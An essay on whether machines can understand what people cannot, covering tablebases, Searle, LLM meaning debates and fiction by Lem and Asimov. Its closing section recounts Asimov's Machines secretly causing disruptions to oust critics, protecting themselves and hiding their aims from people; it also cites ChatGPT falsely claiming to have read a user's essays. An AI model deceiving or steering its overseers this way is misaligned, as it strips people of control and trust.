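# Whether machines can understand what humans cannot, and what speculative fiction suggests about the limits of human comprehension of AI

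## What would it mean for a machine to understand something that people cannot?

Philosophers since at least Aristotle have distinguished having a correct answer from understanding it. The distinction now matters in practice because computers, especially artificial intelligence (AI) systems, produce results that people can confirm and use without being able to say why they are true. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, that is 17 million lines of computer code long (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Novelists such as Stanisław Lem had imagined such results, and the minds that might produce them, decades earlier. Some people think these results suggest that machines can understand things humans cannot. Others expect mathematicians and scientists to understand the results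 eventually, or think they are calculations that nobody understands, including the machine.

Chess offers a similar case that is much older than today's AI and easier to grasp. An endgame tablebase records every position that can arise with a given small set of pieces. A program builds it backwards from checkmate, as Lichess' *Op1* describes for the newest tables. It lists the positions in which one side is already mated, then those from which a player can force one of them in a single move, and so on until there are no more to add. Every other position is a draw. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) presented a position with king, rook and knight against king and two knights, in which White can force a win in 262 moves. The only winning first move is a quiet king move, made when the two sides' pieces are not in contact and nothing is under threat. Any other move lets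 Black draw. If the black king were one square away, on a2, b2 or c1, White could not force a win.

Nobody doubts the answer, since anyone with enough computing time can rebuild the table and check. Yet ChessBase thought it quite likely that nobody would ever understand the point of the moves. White seems to make no progress for dozens of moves at a time, or hems in the black knights and then lets them go. Larger tables have not made the moves easier to understand. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports a longest known win of 584 moves, and IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) still describes the new records from each advance as "hard-to-fathom".

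### Knowing, explaining and understanding

Verifying an answer means establishing that it is correct, which has been done for the chess position. In medicine, too, a treatment can be verified before anyone knows why it works. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and that they still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni want scientific papers to state whether a finding is only verified or also understood, meaning that people can explain it, defend it and argue with it.

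A person can receive an explanation, an account of why something is so, without understanding much. Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* adapts an example from a fellow philosopher, Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find its house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that the wiring was faulty. The boy now has the correct explanation from a reliable source and can repeat it to his friends. Pritchard denies that the boy understands why the house burned down, because he has no conception of how faulty wiring could start a fire.

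Grimm replies that the boy can hold the explanation in more than one way. He may only accept the sentence, or he may also see that if the wires had been sound, the house would still be standing. In the second case, he has grasped how a change in one thing in the world would change another, and for Grimm, understanding consists in that grasp. A person who has it can answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "What if things were different?" questions. The fire chief can answer far more of them than the boy, so he understands the fire better, but the boy understands something. Similarly, a cook knows that chopping onions makes her eyes water. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds that the knife releases can add that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect, and that an onion without them would not.

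Causation is only one kind of dependence. In an example Grimm takes from Jaegwon Kim, Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on the death of Socrates, but the death did not cause it in the way one billiard ball moves another. This wider notion of dependence is needed for mathematics, where nothing causes anything. In Grimm's example, someone who reads off a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a truth that could not be otherwise, but being told that it is "necessarily" true teaches them nothing more about why. They still do not see how the total follows from the numbers, so that no other total is possible.

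Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science at Radboud University, treats understanding as largely a matter of skill. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, proposed a criterion for when a theory is intelligible to the scientists who use it, which de Regt later developed into a book. According to the review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without performing exact calculations. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of flying molecules can see at once that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside, and needs the equations only to calculate by how much. On this view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it using an intelligible theory and the explanation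 is self-consistent and fits the observations.

De Regt found the idea in the history of physics. In Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), a podcast interview, he describes how Erwin Schrödinger complained in the 1920s that Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics, which used matrices and offered no pictures, was unintelligible. Schrödinger believed that physicists must be able to visualise an atom to understand it. De Regt regards visualisation as a tool that helps many people use a theory but that others can do without. In an earlier case, Christiaan Huygens could follow Newton's mathematics but found it incomprehensible that gravity should act across empty space. Later physicists got used to it. De Regt does not think familiarity is enough for understanding, because a person who has met a term many times but can do nothing with it has not understood it.

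The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that a just-so story, a neat tale made to fit the facts, might also meet these conditions. De Regt is more tolerant of falsehood than most. He thinks the eighteenth-century phlogiston theory, which explained burning by a substance that does not exist, gave chemists some understanding, though the oxygen theory that replaced it gave them more.

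The chess table is a problem for anyone who judges understanding by answers alone. It contains the correct answer to every what-if question about the ending. For example, if the black king were on a1 instead of b1, the win would take 121 moves. By that measure the table would understand the ending perfectly, but hardly anyone would say that it does. Grimm can respond that listing results is different from grasping the relations behind them, but he then has to explain what grasping adds to answering. De Regt's criterion gives a simpler reason to deny that the table understands, because it holds only the results of exact calculation and is useless for any position outside it. Either way, people's failure to understand an answer is no evidence that the machine that produced it understands it.

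In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn and colleagues proposed two conditions for understanding, each of which they considered sufficient. An android, their stand-in for any artificial scientist, has gained understanding if it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context. It has also gained understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert, which is how scientists recognise understanding in one another. The second test can confirm only understanding that people can share. A machine that understood something no person could would always fail it, but because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, failing would not show that the machine lacked understanding. De Regt and his colleagues are instead building a benchmark of "what", "why" and "what if" questions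 for people and machines, though De Regt told Brain Inspired that he is still hesitant to call good answers real understanding.

### The answer, the route and the machine

People who say they do not understand a machine's result may mean the answer, the way the machine reached it, or the machine itself. With the chess table, only the answer is obscure. The program that builds the table is short, any programmer can follow it, and every entry comes from the same simple procedure. The opposite is true when a phone translates a menu, because the diner understands that a dish is chicken but does not know how the phone translated it.

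The phone is hard to understand because of how engineers make such systems. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers representing the input, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, enter a first layer of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own factors, called weights, adds the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is worthless at first. Training means running the network on many examples, measuring how far each output is from the right one, and adjusting every weight slightly to shrink the error. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large network first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text. To write, it computes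 a probability for each possible next piece; a program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further on people's judgments of its replies and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. They are spread over billions of weights, and although an engineer can read any weight, few mean anything on their own.

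Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when its user does not know some of the steps that matter, as with a trained network. Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by using a computer to check more cases than anyone could survey. Heidari and Mohseni recall that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both it and the program. An AI system may find a proof without providing a strategy that anyone has understood.

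A chemist who knows why a new drug works has lost little if she cannot retrace how a neural network came to propose it, because she is ignorant only about the network. There is reason to suspect that the machine has grasped something about the world that people have missed only when nobody can explain why the drug works. How the network reached its answer matters again when the explanation, if there is one, exists only inside the network.

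### Four barriers

People can have a verified answer without being able to follow why it is right. Sometimes the trouble is length. Nobody can hold a national railway timetable in mind, although a child could check any line of it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day. A shorter version would help, and so would more readers. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that a group can understand something that no member understands in full, as long as the members understand the parts between them.

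More often people lack the training. A patient looks at an X-ray and sees grey smudges where a radiologist sees a fracture. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?*, remembers knowing as a boy that water has covalent bonds, when "covalent" was little more to him than a glamorous technical word. Lessons fix this because someone already understands the subject and can teach it.

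Missing concepts are harder to overcome. People who have never used money would struggle to follow an explanation of a bank run, even if they were as clever as the speaker and listened carefully, because they would have no concept of deposits or debts. The speaker could at least teach them those concepts. If a machine's answer depended on a concept that no human had, no person could teach it, and people would have to invent it themselves or find a way to get it from the machine.

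Finally, people may be unable to understand something because the human mind cannot form the concepts it requires. A dog can learn that the rattle of car keys means a drive, but no trainer can teach it why the car needs insurance. If some answers are beyond people in the same way, more time or teaching will not help.

Length and lack of training do not by themselves put an explanation beyond human understanding. People can follow each step of a long explanation even if they run out of time, and some people already have the training to follow a specialized one. A machine that overcomes these obstacles does more of what people do, and faster, as a pocket calculator does with long division. A missing concept is a different kind of obstacle, because without it a person cannot even state what depends on what. As long as nobody has the concept, that understanding is closed to everyone, though perhaps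 not forever, as the history of gravity suggests. If the barrier is one of principle, the understanding stays closed to people permanently.

The distinction between what is too long for people to understand and what they cannot understand in principle is less firm than it seems. For Grimm, understanding means grasping how things fit together, and a reader who has checked a quarter of a million pages one at a time may still lack that grasp. People usually come to understand a long argument when someone finds a shorter way to put it. If an argument had no shorter form, its length alone could put it permanently beyond human understanding, even if every idea in it were familiar. A machine with a larger working memory might then understand more than people ever could, without having any concept that they lack.

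The 262-move win is hard to classify. Anyone can check each move against the table, so it may be hard to understand only because it is long. The moves may also follow a strategic idea that players have not yet named, and ChessBase conceded that someone might come to understand the ending after a few decades of intense work. Or the king's quiet step may win only because every alternative happens to fail when followed through a vast number of positions, and there is no shorter reason for a person or a machine to grasp.

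## Can a machine understand anything at all?

A machine that understands nothing cannot understand more than people do, however good its answers are. The best-known argument that computers understand nothing comes from the American philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). The paper discusses programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers can tell that he did not eat it, although this is never stated. Schank's programs could also answer correctly when asked whether he ate it, because they held a stock description of what happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers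 only as tools for studying the mind.

### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of English rules for which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and what he sends back answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does equally well with stories and questions in English, which he understands, but he still doesn't understand a word of the Chinese.

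The argument has four premises:

1. A computer program handles symbols by their form alone, regardless of what they mean.
2. A person could carry out any such program by hand and give the same answers as the computer.
3. The person would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
4. Running the program gives the computer nothing relevant that it does not also give the person.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

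If the argument works, it applies to far more than Schank's programs. A language model does arithmetic on numbers that stand for pieces of text, and a person with enough paper and time could do the same arithmetic by hand. Searle accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that Martians might think with brains made of something else. He rejected only the claim that anything running the right program would thereby think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies his wider target as functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role defines it, whatever material plays that role.

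Critics at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. In reply, Searle had the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Some critics then say that a second subsystem that understands Chinese has formed inside him. Searle answered that the two subsystems are not remotely alike, because the English one includes the knowledge that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one includes only the knowledge of which squiggle follows which.

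Searle assumes here that a process inside a person can understand only what the person understands, which defenders of the system deny. The man can report what he understands, but his report is poor evidence about a process he carries out blindly. Searle complained that his critics simply insisted that the system understood, but they could make the same complaint about his claim that it knew nothing but squiggles. He also argued that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since digestion can be described as information processing. But digestion would answer questions only under an interpretation invented for that purpose, while the room's replies are correct in ordinary Chinese. They could even include replies about what the man in the story would have done if the hamburger had been good.

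Critics at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so it could see and pick up hamburgers. Searle pointed out that they were giving up the claim that handling symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still matching shapes. Here too Searle looks for understanding in the man. A critic can reply that a symbol may stand for hamburgers because of how it is connected to them, even if no one inside the robot knows about the connection.

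Another proposal was to simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes arranged like those neurons, and concluded that neither the man, nor the pipes, nor the two together would understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce thoughts. He left the question of which other materials might have that power to experiment, and his thought experiment offers no test for it.

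### Borrowed meaning and the intentional stance

According to Searle, the man lacks intentionality, the property of being about something, when he handles Chinese. A person's thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger whether or not anyone interprets it. Philosophers call this original intentionality. The words on a menu have only derived intentionality, because they are about food only to the people who write and read them. In Searle's view, a computer's symbols also mean something only to its programmers and users. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because they extend their own purposes to their tools.

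That account fits older software well. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) gives the example of programs that turn weather simulation results into written forecasts. Engineers decide which data the program should express and in what words, so the forecast means what they designed it to mean. Nobody makes such decisions for a chatbot. When ChatGPT writes "those pieces" in a conversation about someone's essays, no designer has decided that the phrase refers to the essays, so if the words mean anything, their meaning does not come directly from the designers.

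The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the division between original and derived intentionality. He held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by assuming that one has them and acts on them sensibly. He called this assumption the intentional stance. Physics is enough to predict how a stone will fall, and knowing what an alarm clock is for is enough to predict when it will ring. The practical way to predict a chess program's moves is to ask what a good player who wanted to win would do. Dennett thought that if this works, there is no further fact about whether the program really wants to win. He thought human intentionality was derived as well, since natural selection built brains to do certain jobs.

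*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) applies the stance to chatbots. A computer scientist might tell a colleague that ChatGPT knows her profession but thinks she wrote a paper nobody has heard of. This makes sense of what the chatbot writes next and is easier than saying that the weights predispose it to emit certain strings. But Shanahan regards it as a loose way of speaking, and notes that nobody can ask a simple text-only chatbot whether a pot is full of water.

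Searle thought such generosity had absurd results. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle held that any theory with that consequence is false. Dennett could accept the thermostat as a trivial case, in which talk of beliefs adds almost nothing to a description of the switch. Look-up tables are a harder case for him. The philosopher Ned Block described a system that would mimic intelligent behaviour by consulting tables, and suggested that it might understand nothing. The chess tablebase is a real example, since its opponent does well to treat it as a player who wants to win and never makes a mistake. If neither Block's system nor the tablebase understands anything, then understanding must depend on how a system produces its behaviour, as well as on how reliably people can predict it.

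### Do a chatbot's words mean anything?

Much of the current dispute is about a chatbot's words, and only indirectly about the chatbot. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

In their main example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though another reading was more natural for her listeners. They argue that the same holds for all words, because any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else, and a speaker has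 to pick out one set of conventions. An ant whose trail in the sand happened to spell out Sita's sentence would not have said anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that language models have no such intentions. Software first converts text into numbered pieces, and "bat" receives the same number in either sense. Engineers then train the model to predict the next piece, so at most it has beliefs about which pieces tend to follow which. The same kind of network can learn from images or protein data, and it has no information about which kind of data its numbers encode. When a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers supply the sensible meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn from it.

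The point about numbering holds only where text enters the network. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that later layers replace each word's initial list of numbers with one that depends on the surrounding words. The network can therefore represent "bat" differently in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Knowing that a network was trained on prediction is also not enough to tell what it has learned. In an early system of this kind, the step from the numbers for "man" to those for "woman" had roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as male or female. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also rejects the argument that a system trained only to predict text could not develop anything as complex as cognition. None of this proves that a model has intentions.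 *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) defends the view that models have internal representations of the world, but treats it as a separate question whether they have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

Stone and Stojnić instead attack the claim that meaning requires intentions. A speaker who tries to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has said "bat", although she never intended to. Similarly, a doctor might mean to text his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but send the message to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions, though the doctor never meant to ask for that test. Stone and Stojnić hold that words are meaningful if they are conventional forms with the right causal history and fit properly into a conversation. Together, Sita's bat and the doctor's text suggest that intentions often help decide which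 meaning words have, but that words can be meaningful even when the right intention is missing.

Externalists go further and look for meaning mainly outside the speaker. They hold that what a word refers to depends on relations to the world and to a community of speakers, and that the speaker may know nothing about many of these relations. People today can talk about Aristotle because a chain of earlier speakers and writers connects them to him. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) applies this view to machines. Its key premise is that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Most of what a chatbot has absorbed under the name "Aristotle" goes back to Aristotle, so its uses of the name refer to him.

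Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the example of the name Muhammad, which millions of people share. If most of the text containing that name traces back to a famous boxer, a system that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. They add that a causal link alone does not make one thing represent another. The sun causes sunburn, but sunburn is not about the sun. Cappelen and Dever have since argued that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. Stone and Stojnić object that this does not explain what such a system's intentions would consist of.

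Grindrod accepts that a model trained only on prediction probably has no mental states about the world. Such a model would do just as well on an invented language whose words referred to nothing. His key premise is that using a word meaningfully depends on taking part in a practice that other people have already set up, and does not require a mind behind each use. One version of this idea comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished a name's producers from its consumers. Producers deal directly with the name's bearer and keep the information about it up to date, while consumers only draw on that information. Everyone now alive is a consumer of "Aristotle", and a chatbot is a consumer of every name it uses. Another version comes from Ruth Millikan, who held that a word gets its function from the past uses that led people to keep repeating it. A language model repeats words because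 its training has tracked that history, whereas the ant's trail matches a sentence by coincidence.

Ambiguity is the main difficulty for Grindrod too. Evans kept a role for the speaker's intentions because, when two people share a name, something has to determine which practice a speaker is joining. Grindrod suggests that the later conversation might determine this. That seems plausible if a chatbot goes on to discuss boxing, but less so if it stops after one sentence.

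Even if these defences succeed, they show little about understanding. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar", as their main example illustrates. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It replied that it had read every word, and quoted lines she had never written. Those statements were false, so they must have meant something. But ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, so it could not have understood them.

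### Testing for understanding

A more direct approach is to define understanding and test machines for it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measurements, while EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. Anyone who equates understanding with test scores must conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better.

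Chen and colleagues describe two ways to avoid that result. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside a system. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP contains only a list. On an ability-based account, understanding depends on what a system can do, including in new cases. Only EQUATION can answer a question about a time missing from the table.

Either account can also require a system to have the right history, such as real contact with the things it is supposed to understand, or to have conscious experience. Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* depicts intelligence without such experience. Chen and colleagues do not choose among these accounts, but they want researchers to state which one they are using, because a high score that counts as understanding on one account may be at best indirect evidence of it on another.

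Studies of what networks learn offer evidence both for and against machine understanding. Researchers trained a language model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal states. A model trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but its predictions implied a street map containing impossible streets. Neither examining a network's internal states nor testing its performance is conclusive, because a network may hold information it doesn't use, and developers may tune a system to a test until a high score is little evidence of any other ability.

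*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) quotes the three conditions of a benchmark for understanding that Kristian Gonzalez Barman, de Regt and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this benchmark, an agent understands a phenomenon to the extent that it has a sufficiently complete representation of it, can generate consistent explanations that fit the evidence, and can correctly work out what would happen in a broad range of other circumstances. Stuart doubts that tests of behaviour can show whether a machine has a representation. Several philosophers deny that the algorithms used in science contain representations at all.

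Stuart's main objection is that the benchmark measures abilities, whereas understanding requires skills. Seeing is an ability that most people have and deserve no credit for, while spotting a tumour on an X-ray is a skill that a radiologist learns through deliberate practice. Stuart holds that an agent understands something only if it is responsible for having the relevant skills, which requires it to be aware of what it is doing and in control of it. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not aware of what a protein is. Stuart argues that if responsibility did not matter, calculators and telescopes would count as understanding things, since their abilities far exceed people's.

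The benchmark already excludes a calculator, though, because a calculator cannot explain anything or predict what would follow if the world were different. The responsibility condition also has odd results for people. Suppose a woman woke from an operation able to explain how any protein folds and predict the effect of any change to it. She would deserve no credit, but it would be strange to deny that she understood protein folding. Responsibility seems to matter more to whether someone earns praise for understanding than to whether they understand. Stuart also adopts the view that machines lack awareness and control without trying to prove it, describing it as the majority view among philosophers of AI.

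### What each view allows

If Searle is right, a computer cannot come to understand more than people do merely by running a better program. It might discover things that people understand only later, or never, but it would not understand them itself.

Dennett's view allows a machine to understand more than people do, but people would have trouble noticing. To take the intentional stance, an interpreter has to say what the machine believes, and she can ascribe only beliefs that she can express. If some of those beliefs had alien content, meaning content that people could not express in any human language, she would see the machine keep succeeding but could not say why.

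Externalists and Grindrod can leave open whether the machine understands, but their theories limit what it could tell people in ordinary language. If a chatbot's words get their meaning from human use, people could also say whatever it says in those words, even if they could not see why it was true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the chatbot says anything, but people could still learn from the meaning they read into its output.

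Ability-based accounts are the most favourable to machines. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding of humans. A machine with only functional understanding could understand more than any person if it could explain more and correctly answer more what-if questions. People could check many of its predictions by experiment, but they could not judge an explanation they couldn't follow. On a model-based account, they would have to look for the machine's understanding inside the network. Stuart would deny that the machine understood anything by itself, but he accepts that a laboratory can understand protein folding by combining its members' skills with AlphaFold's abilities.

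All these views allow for correct answers that no human or machine understands. The chess tablebase contains billions of them, and a machine's proof could be another example if no person could follow it and the machine could only print it out. Mathematicians could test whether the machine understands its proof by asking which step would fail without a certain assumption, or whether the same method would solve a related problem. If it could answer many such questions about a proof that no mathematician could follow, that would be evidence that it understood something people did not, at least for anyone who judges understanding by what a system can do.

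## How has fiction imagined machines whose thinking people cannot follow?

A novelist can declare that a machine understands more than people do without testing it. The novelist must then explain why people cannot catch up and imagine how they would live with such a machine. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem gave the most radical explanation, which is that the human brain is the obstacle.

### Zones of silence

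Lem published part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the whole in 1981. It presents a computer's lectures, framed by texts from the scientists who worked with it. In the story, which appears in English in the collection *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Pentagon builds a series of ever more intelligent machines to plan its wars. The fourteenth, Golem XIV, announces that it has no interest in American military supremacy and would rather think about philosophy. Other machines in the programme turn out much the same. The United States has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers", where "luminal" means that they compute with light. The Pentagon lends Golem to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where it lectures to invited guests.

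Irving Creve, the fictional editor, explains that most of what Golem says is unsuitable for general publication because some of it requires specialist knowledge and some would be incomprehensible to anyone living. Before the lectures begin, Lem therefore distinguishes a lack of training from a limit that training cannot remove. In the lecture about itself, Golem tries to describe that limit to its human audience.

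Golem asks its listeners to picture a human brain inflating like a balloon. Its IQ climbs to two hundred, three hundred, four hundred, and then the brain enters a "zone of silence" and stops working, because it can no longer run as the smaller brain it was and is not yet organised as the next kind. If it emerges, it thinks differently as well as more powerfully. Another zone lies above that one, and Golem does not know how many there are.

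Evolution cannot take a species through a zone of silence, because an animal with a paralysed brain would die before its descendants could benefit. Golem got through the first zone by dividing itself into a part that needed rebuilding and a part that did the rebuilding, and it admits that it was lucky. A growing mind cannot know in advance whether it is entering a tunnel or a trap, because it can work out the plan for each level only from the level above.

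Golem supports this with a comparison to a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, cannot prove some true statements about numbers. The comparison is loose, because mathematicians who meet such a statement can adopt a further axiom without becoming a different kind of creature, and the theorem does not concern kinds of brain.

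Golem's remarks about chimpanzees are more persuasive. Researchers had begun talking with chimpanzees in sign language. Golem points out that a man can present himself to a chimpanzee as a keeper, a father or a juggler, but not as a priest or a mathematician. The chimpanzee can see an ascetic sitting on a pillar, but nobody could explain to it why he stays there. Even exceptional talent would not help the chimpanzee much. Golem holds that members of one species differ less from each other than from members of another, so it is better to be an ordinary man than a chimpanzee of genius.

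Golem then says, "You may therefore learn without limit, but only in a human way." Human knowledge could go on growing without ever including what Golem knows, just as a traveller can walk east for ever along a line of latitude without getting any nearer to the pole. If that is possible, the steady progress of science is no evidence that people can understand everything.

The audience follows much of Golem's lecture, which looks like a counterexample. Golem explains that a higher mind can contain a lower one's picture of the world and speak through it. It therefore talks about stars and gravity in terms of human physics, and warns that its images mislead. When it tries to describe its own thinking, it can say only that, for it, pondering a thing is a hybrid of thinking about the thing and creating it. It compares the difficulty to that of a man explaining his structure to an amoeba. The listeners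 can repeat the word "hybrid", much as the boy whose house burned down can repeat that the wiring was faulty, but they cannot use it to reason further.

The Pentagon had hoped for more from another machine, Honest Annie, whose name is short for "annihilator". After nine months of education she stopped answering anyone, and her builders considered her a disappointment. Golem places her one zone above itself. She needs no electricity, because she releases nuclear energy by thinking. Golem has had some contact with her, never in a human language, and says that what she tells it adds nothing to its own guesses. Without Annie, a reader might take Golem for the highest form of intelligence. Golem says that it stands only a little higher than its listeners and compares itself to Gulliver, a mediocre man who looked like a giant in Lilliput. Lem.pl, the writer's official site, goes much further and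 describes Golem as a computer that "infinitely overshadows human intelligence".

Annie's case also shows that people cannot judge the status of machines that may be more intelligent than they are. When she stopped responding, her builders could not know whether she had outgrown them or broken down. The engineers had rejected Golem XIII for a "schizophrenic defect". Golem XIV says that Golem XIII had actually gone higher than its successor and then got stuck, but people have only Golem XIV's word for this and for its account of Annie.

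A few hours after the lecture, both machines briefly draw extra power and then fall silent for good. Investigators find worn contacts and weak radioactivity, and most conclude that the machines damaged themselves on purpose so that nobody could revive them. Television commentators say Golem was already in decay when it gave the lecture. A colleague of Creve's, who writes the afterword, instead reads the lecture as a farewell that its audience did not want to hear. He cannot say whether Golem climbed to another level or died trying. The world loses interest surprisingly fast. People know that the chess tablebase's moves are right, but nobody in Lem's book can verify what Golem said about higher minds, so they cannot tell whether it was brilliant or mad.

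The afterword also gives a milder reason why a superior mind might keep quiet. If alchemists had been given quantum mechanics, they would have built neither bombs nor reactors, because the theory would have connected with nothing they knew. That kind of barrier disappears with time, since later chemists and physicists did learn quantum mechanics, but a zone of silence does not. Golem recommends that people cross it by redesigning themselves, but those who then understood would no longer be human beings as they are now.

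Lem later called the book a magnifying projector that enlarged his own views. He wanted Golem to think slightly beyond the limits of human thought, but he disagreed with its advice that humans should leave their humanity behind. He also thought people were already meeting some of those limits without any thinking machine. In an interview with Csicsery-Ronay (1986), *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, he said that the results of physics were beginning to exceed people's powers of reasoning, and gave the "colours" and "smells" of quarks as an example.

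Owczarek (2019), in *Reason Liberated. Golem XIV as an Example of Singularity*, reads Lem's *Golem XIV* as a depiction of the technological singularity, a point beyond which nobody can predict what artificial intelligence will do. She adds that Lem was far from believing in all-powerful computers. The book supports her point, since Golem runs on electricity that people pay for and admits that its knowledge of the higher zones is mostly conjecture.

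### Reasons that the Machines keep to themselves

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", a story set in 2052. Four computers, known as the Machines, run the economies of the world's four regions and have ended famine and unemployment. Then small problems appear, such as overproduction at a steel company and delays on a canal. Deseret News (2026) describes the Machines as starting to "glitch". When Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the Machines what is happening, they reply that the matter "admits of no explanation".

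Byerley cannot have the Machines checked either. Mathematicians spent years designing a first electronic brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated the process about ten times. According to Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*, this leaves no way for humans to check the Machines unaided. Each Machine also processes more data than anyone could read.

Nothing in the story suggests that the Machines have concepts that people lack, so people cannot follow their reasoning mostly because it is too long. One regional official insists that a Machine is only a tool and that humans must still devise new concepts. He also describes how experienced cotton buyers grade a sample by its feel but cannot explain how they do it, so nobody can give the Machine their method.

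Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, solves Byerley's puzzle without following any of the Machines' calculations. In Asimov's stories, the First Law forbids every robot to harm a human being. Calvin reasons that the Machines apply this law to humanity as a whole, and that they must protect themselves because humanity now depends on them. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* summarises her conclusion that the Machines deliberately cause the disturbances to remove members of the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine group, from positions of power. These people lose only a job or some influence.

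Calvin takes what Dennett would later call the intentional stance. She asks what a machine with this goal would do, and the answer fits the pattern of errors. Byerley follows her explanation, which takes only a few minutes, so the errors were never beyond human understanding. The Machines had withheld the reason. Calvin points out that they refused to give an explanation but never denied that one existed. People would be hurt to learn that they no longer controlled their own future, and the First Law does not allow the Machines to hurt them.

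Calvin cannot say where the Machines are leading humanity. The best future might be wholly urban or a return to farming, and only the Machines have the data to tell. Byerley is stunned that mankind may have lost its say. According to the LitCharts summary, she replies that people never had one, because economic and social pressures beyond their grasp had always governed their lives. That is true of slumps and wars, but economists could study a slump, argue about its causes and sometimes prevent the next one. The Machines can anticipate anyone who studies them, and they have a motive to hide where they are leading humanity.

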